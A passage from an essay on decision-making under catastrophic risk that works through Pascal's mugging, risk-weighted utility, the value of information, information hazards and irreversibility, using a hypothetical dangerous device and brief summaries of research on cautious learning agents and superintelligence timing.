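- Accept every swap. This is recklessness, the view that any tiny chance of a large enough prize is better than a good prize for certain.
- Refuse at some point, however good the offer. This is timidity, the view that a slight fall in probability can sometimes outweigh any increase in the prize.
- Agree that each ticket is better than the one before, but deny that the last is better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the rule that someone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

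Beckstead and Thomas don't examine the third response in depth, but they aren't inclined to accept it. Under that response, the dying person could compare each neighbouring pair of tickets but would have no clear way to choose from the whole set.

The same problem arises with harms. A 99.9% chance of ten years of misery seems worse than one year for certain, and the comparison can be repeated with much longer suffering at slightly lower odds each time. Someone who accepts every step would choose 1,000 years of suffering for certain over a one-in-a-trillion chance of suffering for much longer.

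A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging turns this into a threat. Suppose a stranger tells the finder to activate the device, or he will use magical powers to make 10⁴⁰ people suffer. The finder thinks there is only one chance in 10²⁰ that he can do it. If harm is proportional to the number of victims, the expected harm from refusing is still equal to 10²⁰ people suffering, far more people than are alive. A reckless finder would obey, and if it thought the threat even less likely, the stranger could threaten more people.

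One answer is that larger threats are less believable. If a threat against ten times as many people is less than a tenth as likely to be true, the stranger gains nothing by exaggerating. As in the dismal theorem, the result depends on whether probabilities fall faster than losses rise, and it isn't obvious that they always do. Another answer is that the stranger might be just as likely to hurt people if the finder obeys. But he has said otherwise, which may be very weak evidence that obeying helps, and a reckless finder can't ignore even that when the stakes are this high.

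If the finder assigns the catastrophe a value of minus infinity, any option with some chance of catastrophe also has an expected value of minus infinity, so the calculation gives the same result for a 1% risk and a 99% risk. The finder could instead choose whichever option made the catastrophe least likely, but would then give up any finite benefit for the slightest reduction in risk.

### Putting a limit on how bad an outcome can be

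The most natural way to resist the mugger is to limit how much any outcome can count. In expected value theory, timidity about harms is equivalent to such a limit. If nothing can be worse than −1,000,000, and heeding a threat would mean losing a benefit of 100, the finder can ignore the threat when its probability is below about one in 10,000.

The limit seems plausible for extinction, since nobody can die twice. It is much less plausible for suffering. Suppose 10¹⁰ people suffering for a year is already close to the limit. In another example from Beckstead and Thomas, a fair coin decides between misery for many people and a pleasant time for one person:

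| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10¹⁰ people suffer for a year | One person has one enjoyable day |
| Option B | 10⁸⁰ people suffer for a year | One person has two enjoyable days |

The extra suffering in option B counts for almost nothing, so the second enjoyable day makes B the better choice. This seems absurd, and the 50% probability is an ordinary one.

A limit can also make distant events relevant to local choices. If enough terrible things have happened in other galaxies, the total may already be close to the limit, and a catastrophe on Earth would add little to it. The finder would therefore need to know about the history of the universe before deciding what to do with the device.

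A theory that sets no limit on how much an outcome can count also has serious problems. One comes from the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, though every prize is finite. The theory therefore ranks the gamble above every prize it offers, and someone who followed the theory would trade whatever they won for another play. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar gamble causes problems for every reckless theory, including those that don't use expected utility.

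### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another way to resist the mugger is to treat any sufficiently small probability as zero. In its simplest form, this rule's result depends on how the finder divides up the outcomes, as it did with the principle of indifference. Suppose the finder ignores any probability below 0.1%, and the device has a 2% risk of catastrophe, divided equally among forty kinds. Each kind has a probability of 0.05%, so the finder would ignore all forty, but would count the same risk if it were treated as a single outcome.

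Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, in which the finder ranks the outcomes from worst to best. Except to break ties, the finder disregards only those at the extreme ends, whose combined probability is below the threshold. The finder would then disregard only the two worst of the forty catastrophes, but those two might account for most of the expected loss. The size of a harm also stops mattering just below the threshold, so a chance of 10⁸⁰ people suffering for a year could count as no worse than a very slightly higher chance of one person suffering for an hour.

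The threshold would also have to be very low. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, notes that climate scientists use "extremely unlikely" for probabilities of up to 5%, a range that includes most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes. Even a 0.1% threshold is dangerous for someone who relies on it often, because a thousand independent risks of 0.1% together give a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

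The finder can avoid most of these puzzles because a 2% risk isn't tiny, and neither is the break-even probability of 0.1% for a catastrophe worth −100,000. It can take such risks seriously without agreeing that it should obey the mugger.

### Giving more weight to worse outcomes

Buchak thinks a rational person may give worse outcomes more weight than they would get from their probabilities alone, and her theory of risk-weighted expected utility describes how.

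To apply it to the device, start from the worst outcome, −1,000. Success would improve on this by 1,100 and has a probability of 1 − p. The ordinary expected value is therefore −1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,100. Buchak replaces the probability of doing better with a function of it, r, which represents the person's attitude to risk:

Risk-weighted value = −1,000 + r(1 − p) × 1,100

If r(q) = q², one of her examples of a cautious attitude, and p is 5%, then r(0.95) = 0.9025. The risk-weighted value of using the device is −1,000 + 992.75 = −7.25, compared with an expected value of +45, so the finder withholds it. The break-even probability of catastrophe falls from 9.1% to about 4.7%.

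When there are more than two outcomes, the person multiplies each successive improvement by r of the probability of doing at least that well, then adds the results. So the worst case alone doesn't determine the choice. At p = 5%, raising the benefit from 100 to 109 would be enough to make using the device the better choice again.

With this choice of r, a small risk counts for nearly twice its probability, so a 5% chance of catastrophe gets a weight of 9.75%. This matters when the decision is close, but it has much less effect than changing the catastrophe's value from −1,000 to −100,000, which divides the break-even probability by about 91.

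Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, distinguishes this attitude from the more familiar reason for avoiding risk, that each extra dollar is worth less than the last. The familiar reason concerns how much someone values the outcomes, but two people who value every outcome identically could still disagree about how much a bad outcome should count against a good one. Such disagreements most affect choices that people make only once and that could go very badly, like the finder's.

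The finder is also choosing for everyone else, mostly without knowing their attitudes to risk. Buchak argues that when choosing for others, the decision-maker should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be, and take only the risks that all reasonable people would accept. She offers this rule as an alternative to the precautionary principle, one that also considers the downsides of precaution.

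### Two kinds of worst-case reasoning

Maxmin also recommends caution, but for a different reason. Buchak distinguishes ambiguity aversion from risk aversion in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023). Someone who is averse to ambiguity acts as if the unfavourable probabilities were correct when they can't assign precise ones. Someone who is averse to risk gives more weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are precise.

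New evidence can therefore affect them differently. If tests established that p was exactly 5%, a finder who withheld the device only because of ambiguity would use it, since its expected value is +45, but a finder with r(q) = q² would still withhold it. Buchak thinks risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle because it identifies the ethical facts that should matter to the principle's supporters. This seems right for the finder, since knowing the exact odds doesn't make the possible end of civilization any less serious.

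### Objections to risk-weighting

Risk-weighting doesn't protect the finder from Pascal's mugger. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, it still multiplies the utility of an outcome by some number above zero, so a large enough utility can make up for any probability, however small. A cautious risk function r makes the finder even more vulnerable to threats, because it gives the threatened harm extra weight.

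The theory also does not determine how cautious to be. With r(q) = q^1.5 instead of q², the value of using the device at p = 5% rises from −7.25 to about +18.5, which reverses the decision. Buchak accepts that there is little hope that everyone will agree on one attitude to risk.

A more technical objection is that the theory can make the finder's choice depend on possibilities in which that choice has no effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that another discovery will soon provide the whole benefit and make the device harmless. In that case, the result is +100 whatever the finder plans to do. With r(q) = q², planning to use the device has a risk-weighted value of about +46, and planning to withhold it has a value of +25. But if the finder then learns that there will be no such discovery, using the device is worth −7.25 again, so the finder abandons its plan. A defender could say that the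 plan was less risky because the overall chance of catastrophe was 2.5% rather than 5%. The finder would still do better to predict its change of mind before paying anyone to prepare the device.

It is also easy to count the same caution twice by putting −1,000 into Buchak's formula. The gambling method derived that figure from the finder's indifference at a 1 in 11 chance of catastrophe, assuming that the finder maximises expected utility. If the finder actually weights risks with r(q) = q², the same indifference implies a catastrophe worth only about −476. Putting −476 into the formula gives a break-even probability of 1 in 11, which matches the finder's original indifference.

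## The value of finding out before acting

When the finder puts p, the probability that the device is dangerous, at 10%, using the device has an expected value of −10, so withholding it, which has a value of 0, is better. But there is a 90% chance that the withheld device is benign. If the finder could learn for certain which kind it had, it would use a benign device and withhold a dangerous one, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 = 90. Perfect information is therefore worth 90, because the finder can get at most 0 without it.

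Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous devices but also 20% of benign ones:

| Result | Benign | Dangerous | Risk after this result | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 72% | 1% | 1.4% | Use |
| Flag | 18% | 9% | 33.3% | Withhold |

If the finder uses the device only if it passes the test, the expected value is 0.72 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 62. The test is therefore worth 62, even though two out of three flags are false alarms.

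The same test can be worth much less to a finder with a different credence:

| p | Best expected value without information | Value of perfect information | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +78 | 20 | 0 |
| 5% | +45 | 50 | 26 |
| 10% | 0 | 90 | 62 |
| 20% | 0 | 80 | 44 |

If the risk of catastrophe before testing is 2%, the test is worth nothing, because the finder would use the device whatever the result. Even a flag would raise the risk only to 8.4%, below the break-even probability of 9.1%. The test is also worthless if the initial risk is above about 44%, because even a pass would leave the risk above break-even.

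Higher stakes can make information more valuable. Suppose a working device is worth 200 and a catastrophe −1,900. At p = 10%, using the device still has an expected value of −10, but the test is now worth 125. *Risk and the Value of Information in Irreversible Decisions* (Gersbach, 1997) finds that more risk generally raises the value of information when payoffs are linear, but can raise or lower it in other cases.

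### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if the information might change what the agent does. Frank Ramsey had already made a similar argument in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The proof compares two ways of choosing. Let V(A, E) be the expected value of act A after test result E. An agent who chooses without the test has to pick one act for every result, so the best it can do is

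max over A of [ Σ P(E) × V(A, E) ]

where Σ adds up the results. An agent who sees the result first can pick a different act each time, and gets

Σ P(E) × [ max over A of V(A, E) ]

For each result, the best act is at least as good as whichever act the agent would have picked in advance. This remains true after averaging over the results, so the second total can't be smaller than the first. In the example, using the device contributes +62 from the cases where it passes the test and −72 from the cases where it fails. Without the test, the finder has to accept both or neither, so testing first lets the finder keep the +62 and avoid the −72.

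The theorem concerns expected value, so an agent can still be unlucky. The test has an 18% chance of stopping the finder from using a benign device.

The proof also relies on several premises:

- The information is free, meaning that getting it doesn't change the value of any outcome.
- Learning doesn't change which acts are available or how likely they are to succeed.
- The agent updates its credences by Bayes' rule, and expects to do so.
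- The agent maximises expected utility.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and examines the proof's assumptions. Someone who finds a dangerous device has reason to doubt each of them.

### When study has a price

If the test's drawbacks add up to less than 62 on the same scale, the finder should still run it. Perfect information would be worth 90, so no study of the device can be worth more than that. Waiting for the results is also a drawback, since it postpones the benefits and gives other people time to act.

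Finding something out can also have a drawback even when it costs no money. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, imagine someone who is deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* when a friend offers to reveal the murderer. The offer isn't free in Good's sense, because knowing the ending would make the book less enjoyable.

To compare the price of research with its benefits, the finder needs to put a value on the catastrophe, which is hard to settle. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, tries to avoid this problem for global catastrophic risks, where published estimates of the value of preventing a catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity. He ranks protective measures by how much they reduce the annual probability of a catastrophe per dollar. Research is then worth paying for until its cost brings the best measure after research down to the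 same reduction per dollar as the best measure before it. This gives a maximum price of

cost of the measure chosen before research × (risk reduction after research / risk reduction before research) − cost of the measure chosen after research

For example, suppose a $10 billion measure would reduce the annual risk by two in a million, and research would reveal another measure at the same price that reduces it by three in a million. The second measure reduces the risk 1.5 times as much, so the research is worth up to $10 billion × 1.5 − $10 billion = $5 billion.

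Barrett illustrates the method with two measures. Tracking and deflecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years, but would work only on objects that telescopes can see in time. Storing a year's food for everyone would cost $1.8 trillion and would also help after a nuclear war or the impact of a dark comet. He assumes that each measure would cut the risks it covers by 10% to 90%.

| Dangers considered | More cost-effective measure on average | Chance that it really is the better one | Value of perfect information |
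|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Deflection | 99.9% | $400 million |
| Asteroids, comets and nuclear war | Food storage | 80% | $2 billion |

Barrett calls these figures highly idealised. He uses them to argue that people should assess catastrophic risks together, because including nuclear war in the analysis changes the recommended measure and makes research five times as valuable.

The $400 million figure is hard to interpret. In Good's theorem, information has value only if it might change the agent's choice, and here it would change the choice in about one case in a thousand. Barrett notes that his formula can give research a positive value even if the research doesn't change which measure is best, so the formula seems to capture something other than the benefit of better decisions.

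The method would also be of limited use to the finder because it counts only reductions in risk. If withholding the device is safe and costs nothing, no research could improve on that. The finder has reason to study the device only because a working one would be valuable, and weighing that benefit against the danger again requires figures like +100 and −1,000.

### Tests that can set the device off

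So far, the test has left the device as it was. But a test might activate it. Suppose that testing a dangerous device has a probability q of causing the catastrophe. The value of the test is then

62 − 90q

The coefficient is 90 rather than 100 because the test misses a tenth of dangerous devices anyway, and the finder would then use them. Testing is better than withholding when q is below 62/90, or about 0.69.

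The limit is high because the device is probably benign, in which case the test can't do any harm. At q = 0.5, the test is still worth 17, even though the total chance of a catastrophe from testing and any later use is 5.5%. The limit also depends heavily on the catastrophe's value. If that value is −4,900 instead of −1,000, the test is better than withholding only when q is below about 0.05.

The obvious solution is to run a smaller test, but smaller tests may also reveal less. If d is the probability that a test flags a dangerous device that it hasn't set off, and the false alarm rate is still 20%, the value of testing and then using the device after a pass is

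100 × d × (1 − q) − 28

Here are three versions of the test, with invented figures:

| Test | Flags a dangerous device (d) | Sets off a dangerous device (q) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full power | 90% | 50% | 17 |
| Reduced power | 70% | 10% | 35 |
| Minimal power | 25% | 0% | 0 |

The test at minimal power is safe but useless, because the risk would still be 9.4% after a pass and the finder would withhold the device whatever the result. A hundred passes on tests like this would be strong evidence only if each test had an independent chance of revealing the danger. If the device is dangerous only above a certain power, it will pass every test below that power.

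People feared that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Setting off ordinary explosives could not have settled the question, because the margin of safety shrank as the temperature rose and ordinary explosives don't get nearly as hot.

Some devices may be impossible to test on a small scale. Even reading Hippke and Learned's compressed message involves using part of it. The finder can still learn about such a device without activating it, for example from where it was found and what was stored with it.

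### Trusting oneself with the result

Good assumed that agents are certain they will respond to evidence correctly. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that people often have good reasons to doubt this, and that someone who doubts it can be rationally required to refuse free, relevant information.

Suppose p is 20%, so the test is worth 44 to a finder who will follow the result. But this finder knows it is impatient, and there is some chance, m, that it will explain away a flag and use the device anyway. Using the device regardless of the result is worth −120, so the test is worth 44 × (1 − m) − 120 × m, which is negative when m is above about 27%. In that case, a finder that would leave the device unused without a test should not run the test.

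This is a realistic worry for a project with a large budget and a public deadline. It's also the danger in Hippke and Learned's story of the guard with a dying daughter, where the thing under study can influence how people interpret what they learn. The finder could write down in advance which results would stop it, or give the decision to someone who didn't run the test. If these precautions bring m below 27%, the test is worth running again.

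### Cautious finders who would rather not know

An agent that handles evidence perfectly but doesn't maximise expected utility may also avoid free information. Bradley and Steele credit earlier examples to Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, among others. In Bradley and Steele's own example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colours are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is exactly 50%, so the bet's expected value is 1.

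Now suppose the agent can learn which urn the coin selected. Either urn might contain anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, so the chance of black widens from 50% to a range of 0% to 100%. This widening is called dilation. An agent who follows maxmin expected utility would now refuse the bet and get 0, because the bet's lowest expected value is −1. It can predict this, so it would give up as much as 1 to avoid learning which urn it was.

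The same thing could happen with the device. Suppose the finder knows that exactly 5% of such devices are dangerous. Each device has a circle or a square under its cover. The two marks are equally common, but the finder has no idea how the dangerous devices are divided between them. If the finder doesn't look, using the device is worth +45. Once it has seen either mark, the risk could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. At 10%, using the device is worth −10, so the finder doesn't use it, and it would therefore give up as much as 45 in value to keep the cover closed.

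Bradley and Steele explain the puzzle by treating a range of probabilities as a committee. Suppose one member is sure that all the dangerous devices have circles, and another is sure that they all have squares. Either member, if in charge alone, would want to look at the mark, because they could then use the devices with the safe mark and expect 50 instead of 45. Good's theorem applies to each of them. But both know that the committee follows its most pessimistic member and will withhold the device whichever mark it finds, so they agree not to look.

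Bradley and Steele prefer the more permissive rule that Mogensen applied to charity. It excludes an act only if another is better under every probability in the range. They prove that this rule always permits an agent to accept free information. Levi's rule of E-admissibility also always permits this. Bradley and Steele's preferred rule may also permit the agent to pay to avoid the information, but they argue that no plausible rule for ranges of probabilities can do better.

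But Levi's rule loses this advantage when the agent uses maxmin to choose among the permitted acts, as Levi proposed. After the finder sees the mark, the rule permits both using and withholding the device, and maxmin then selects withholding. The finder foresees this and again refuses to look. The cautious second step that seemed attractive for choosing under ambiguity therefore has a drawback when the finder can also study the device.

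Risk-weighted agents can have similar problems. In the earlier example of a discovery that might make the device harmless, a finder with Buchak's cautious attitude to risk, r(q) = q², valued a plan to use the device at about +46 and a plan to withhold it at +25. If someone offers to tell the finder now whether the discovery will happen, the finder knows it would withhold the device after bad news. Accepting is therefore worth only +25, so the finder would rather not hear. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, argue that if this kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs.

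These examples don't give cautious finders a general excuse for not investigating. A finder who puts p between 2% and 20% and follows maxmin would still accept the ordinary test. It would use the device after a pass, when the highest risk in its range is about 3%, and withhold after a flag. This plan has an expected value of at least 44 for every p in the range, compared with 0 for withholding without a test. A finder with r(q) = q² and p = 10% would also accept the test, valuing it at about 32. Such finders refuse information mainly when it would make them more cautious without telling them much about whether the device is safe, and they can anticipate that before they look.

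### Knowledge that is dangerous once it exists

Good's agent uses what it learns to make one choice, and its knowledge affects nobody else. But studying a powerful device could produce knowledge that other people could use too. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, can be hazardous, but so can a general idea, because people can learn from it what is worth attempting.

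Suppose that studying the device reveals a principle that someone could use to build a weapon, and let L be the chance that this leads to a catastrophe. The test is then worth 62 × (1 − L) − 1,000 × L, which is negative when L is above about 5.8%. This limit is much stricter than the 69% for a test that might set the device off, because that test does harm only if the device is dangerous, while revealing the principle might do harm even if the device is benign.

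The finder has to estimate L before it knows what it will discover, and it can't unlearn the result if the estimate was wrong. But it can choose what to investigate. In the example, perfect information is worth 90, and all of that value comes from learning whether the device is dangerous. Learning how the device works adds nothing unless it leads to a better choice. A finder that can check the device's safety without learning how to copy it should usually choose that, although the two may be inseparable with an unfamiliar device.

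### Learning when mistakes can't be undone

Computer scientists face a version of the finder's problem when they design artificial agents that learn by trial and error. Most methods with mathematical guarantees rely on trying every kind of action, which works only if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that assigns probabilities to many models of the world. It adds models to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a chosen level. It then picks the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. This is a form of maxmin in which the designer chooses how wide a range of models to consider. Because such an agent would rarely try anything new, it can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human.

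Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably not cause a kind of event that has never happened, even if its designers never specified which events to avoid. The proofs assume that one of the agent's models is true, and the idealised agent would need far more computing power than any real machine has.

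In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell study an agent that faces a long series of decisions, each with some chance of catastrophe, and can ask a mentor what to do. They show that, in general, any method either keeps asking for help at a steady rate forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But they also give a method that does almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. It requires that the mentor's behaviour be simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, and that what the agent learns in one situation carry over to similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), a follow-up by Plaut and colleagues, extends this to settings where an action can permanently change which situations the agent meets later.

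These results could help a civilization that regularly found devices and could consult someone who already knew how to handle them. The finder of a single device has neither a mentor nor similar cases to learn from. The pessimistic agent is also protected by having the true model somewhere on its list, but a finder with a large catch-all hypothesis can't count on having it.

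## Irreversibility and the value of waiting

An act is irreversible to the extent that it takes away options the agent would otherwise have had later. Being irreversible is different from being bad. The finder loses an option by destroying a useless device, but nobody is worse off. If a test wrecks the laboratory, that's bad, but the finder can rebuild it and try again. A catastrophe is both very bad and irreversible, which makes it easy to confuse the two.

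If the finder could switch off a dangerous device at the first sign of trouble, the loss might be only 20 instead of 1,000. At p = 5%, using the device would then be worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 20 = 94, compared with 45 if nobody can stop it. Even a finder who knew in advance which kind of device it had could expect only 95. With a reliable off switch, the finder can therefore learn whether the device is dangerous by using it, at the risk of only a small loss, and would gain almost nothing by waiting.

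### Quasi-option value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of keeping options open in decisions about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from its guide to cost-benefit analysis, simplifies Arrow and Fisher's argument to two periods. The owner of a forest can preserve it or clear it for farming, and clearing it is irreversible. The owner knows what farming is worth but won't learn what the forest is worth until the second period. Its plants may, for example, contain valuable genetic information.

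Suppose farming is worth 60 in each period. The forest is worth 20 in the first period and either 150 or 10 in the second, with equal chances.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 60 + 60 | 120 |
| Preserve it for good | 20 + ½ × 150 + ½ × 10 | 100 |
| Preserve it now and decide later | 20 + ½ × 150 + ½ × 60 | 125 |

Waiting is better than either clearing the forest now or committing to preserve it for good, because the owner can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 150 and farm the land if it doesn't. An analyst who compared only the two commitments would clear the forest. Quasi-option value is the gain from being able to learn more before taking an irreversible step. The OECD measures it as the difference between the value of waiting and the value of the better commitment. In this example, the difference is 5.

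Henry concluded that people who replace uncertain quantities with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. The OECD explains that analysts who have compared every plan, including waiting, have already counted the quasi-option value. Adding a bonus for caution would count it twice.

### How long the finder should wait

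Suppose the finder will learn after one period whether the device is dangerous, but the delay costs it a share d of the benefit. At p = 5%, using the device now is worth 45. If the finder waits, it will use the device only if it is benign, so waiting is worth

0.95 × 100 × (1 − d) = 95(1 − d)

Waiting is worth more than 45 as long as d is below about 53%. If the delay reduces the benefit by a tenth, waiting is worth 85.5. The finder avoids an expected loss of 50 from a catastrophe and gives up 9.5 in benefits, for a net gain of 40.5.

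| p | Value of using the device now | Waiting is better if d is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +78 | 20% |
| 5% | +45 | 53% |
| 8% | +12 | 87% |
| 10% | −10 | 100% |

At 10%, the finder wouldn't use the device without more information, so it loses nothing by waiting. Delay is a disadvantage only for a finder who is already inclined to use it.

If the finder won't learn anything, waiting only makes things worse, because the benefit shrinks and the risk stays the same. At p = 5%, using the device after a delay is worth 95(1 − d) − 50, or 45 − 95d, which is always less than the 45 it is worth now. This applies to a government that postpones a decision for ten years without funding any research on it, even if it thinks it is being careful.

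Most research falls between these extremes. The test from the previous section, which flags 90% of dangerous devices and 20% of benign ones, would justify a delay that loses up to about 34% of the benefit. Or suppose research has a fixed chance each year of revealing whether the device is dangerous, and each year of delay reduces the remaining benefit by 2%. Waiting for the answer is better than using the device now if that chance is above about 1.8% a year, even though the answer might take decades to arrive.

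*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that investors should commit to a project only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of what they would learn by waiting.

There is little evidence about how much the value of waiting matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right. In a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues estimated that giving up the chance to learn more for a year reduced what people would pay for the improvement by over 75%.

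### When expecting to learn is a reason for less caution

When the finder is choosing between using the device now and waiting, the prospect of learning more may raise the value of waiting, but it can't raise the value of using the device now. That value stays at 45 because nothing the finder learns later could reverse a catastrophe. The effect is less clear when the finder is deciding whether to pay for a precaution or how much to use a device.

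Precautions can be irreversible too. Suppose a stored device has a 5% chance of leaking, and a leak would cause damage of 100 in the first year and 1,000 in total. The finder can prevent this with a vault that costs 20 and has no other use. If the finder will never learn whether the device leaks, it should build the vault now, because the expected damage without one is 50. If it will find out in a year, it should wait, because the expected loss from waiting is only 6, made up of 5 in first-year damage and 1 for a vault it will need only 5% of the time. In this example, the prospect of learning is a reason to take fewer precautions now. The OECD notes that climate policy also involves both kinds of irreversibility, since neither the money spent on cutting emissions nor the warming itself is easy to reverse.

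In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein found a condition that determines which way the effect goes. De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, explains that someone who expects more information is trying to maximise the same thing as before, plus the value the information will have after their first act. They should therefore do less at first if a larger first act makes the information less valuable, and more if it makes the information more valuable. Using the device and building the vault both leave the finder with less use for what it learns later, so expecting to learn is a reason to delay either.

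More precisely, let J(a, ρ) be the best expected utility the agent can still get after a first act of size a, if its beliefs are ρ. Take a larger act a₁ and a smaller act a₀, and consider the difference

J(a₁, ρ) − J(a₀, ρ)

Better information spreads out the beliefs the agent might end up with. If the difference is concave in ρ, this spread lowers its average, and the agent should choose a smaller first act. If it is convex, the agent should choose a larger one. In many problems it is neither, and the condition then doesn't determine whether the first act should be smaller or larger.

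Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found an answer for an important class of problems in which harm builds up with use. In their model, people consume a possibly toxic substance over two periods. The damage comes in the second period and depends on total consumption, less whatever has decayed. Between the periods, scientists report on how toxic the substance is. Gollier and colleagues asked whether people should consume less at first if they expect a more informative report.

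Expecting better information later has two opposing effects on how much people consume now. The information will help them choose their later consumption well, so they expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back now. But their later consumption will also vary more with what they learn, which makes the future more uncertain and gives them a reason to hold back, much as people save more when their income is uncertain.

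If the damage can take only two values, such as none and severe, expecting better information justifies more restraint now if and only if

−v‴/v″ ≥ 2 × (−v″/v′)

where v is the utility of consumption in the second period and the primes denote derivatives. The left side is "prudence", which measures how strongly uncertainty makes someone save. The fraction on the right, −v″/v′, is risk aversion. So prudence has to be at least twice risk aversion.

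In a common family of utility functions, γ represents risk aversion, and the condition holds when γ is at most 1. At exactly 1, learning makes no difference. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, so it is far from certain that the condition holds in practice. In their simulation with γ = 0.5, moving from an uninformative report to the most informative one they tried cut early consumption from 10 to 4. When people also couldn't remove the toxic substance faster than it decayed, early consumption fell below 2. With γ = 2, better information increased early consumption without that constraint, and could raise or lower it with the constraint.

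In this model, irreversibility itself always favours restraint, but other effects can outweigh it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but agrees that it can fail, especially when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

These exceptions matter if the finder can run the device at different power levels and the damage it causes accumulates gradually, but they don't help if the first use could end civilization.

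### A catastrophe that may already be under way

Someone may have used the device before the finder got it, and the harm may take years to appear. The finder then has to decide without knowing whether it is already too late to prevent a catastrophe.

Guillouet and Martimort (2024), in *Acting in the Darkness*, model an activity whose effects add up over time. Once the total passes an unknown tipping point, a catastrophe becomes permanently more likely, but nobody can tell whether this has happened. As it seems more likely that the tipping point has already passed, there is less reason to hold back, so the optimal level of activity rises towards what people would choose if they could not affect the risk.

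The best policy therefore depends on what people did earlier. If later decision-makers can observe those choices, they can work out how likely it is that the tipping point has passed and follow the best policy. If they can't, Guillouet and Martimort find that they act too cautiously. Because they do so little, it seems unlikely that the tipping point has passed, which seems to justify their caution. Guillouet and Martimort see this as a foundation for the precautionary principle, but it explains why people follow the principle more than it shows that they should. The result is also a good reason for the finder to keep careful records of every test.

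In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) use the "legacy" of the past to mean the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe. They compare the situation to skating on thin ice. The ice may hold for a while after the first crack, and how badly things end depends on how far the skater is from the shore when it breaks.

The legacy shrinks if nothing bad happens. Suppose an earlier test of the device had a 5% chance of triggering a catastrophe that takes ten years to appear on average, and is equally likely to appear in any given year if it hasn't yet. After ten quiet years, the legacy is

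(0.05 × 0.37) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.37) ≈ 1.9%

where 0.37 is the chance that a catastrophe already on its way would not yet have appeared. After thirty quiet years it is about 0.3%.

A high legacy should make someone bolder or more cautious depending on whether they can still limit the damage. Liski and Salanié illustrate this with a pandemic in which too many infections might make the health system collapse. A planner who puts a high weight on economic activity, and sees little to gain from preparing for the collapse, becomes fatalistic. In one simulation, this planner would let infections rise to 50 if the collapse had definitely not been triggered, but to 110 if it definitely had. A planner who cares more about preventing deaths does the opposite. In another simulation, infections start at 230 and the planner immediately imposes a lockdown, which lasts longer if the legacy is higher. As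 time passes without a collapse, the planner relaxes the lockdown and eventually lets infections return to 230.

The same reasoning applies to the finder. A high legacy is a reason to move people to safety first and leave the device alone, if moving them could reduce the harm. If nothing could reduce the harm, it is a reason to use the device and enjoy its benefits while they last. Using the device for that reason makes sense if the catastrophe is almost certain, but the argument is also a convenient excuse for a finder who already wanted to use it.

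### When the delay can't be undone

The argument so far has assumed that the finder loses part of the benefit by waiting. But people who die during the delay lose all of it, and no later decision can reverse that.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) bases an argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, on losses of this kind. Bostrom compares developing it to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. The patient could die on the operating table, but without surgery the danger accumulates every day. According to Bostrom, 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence that shared human aims could prevent most of these deaths by accelerating medicine.

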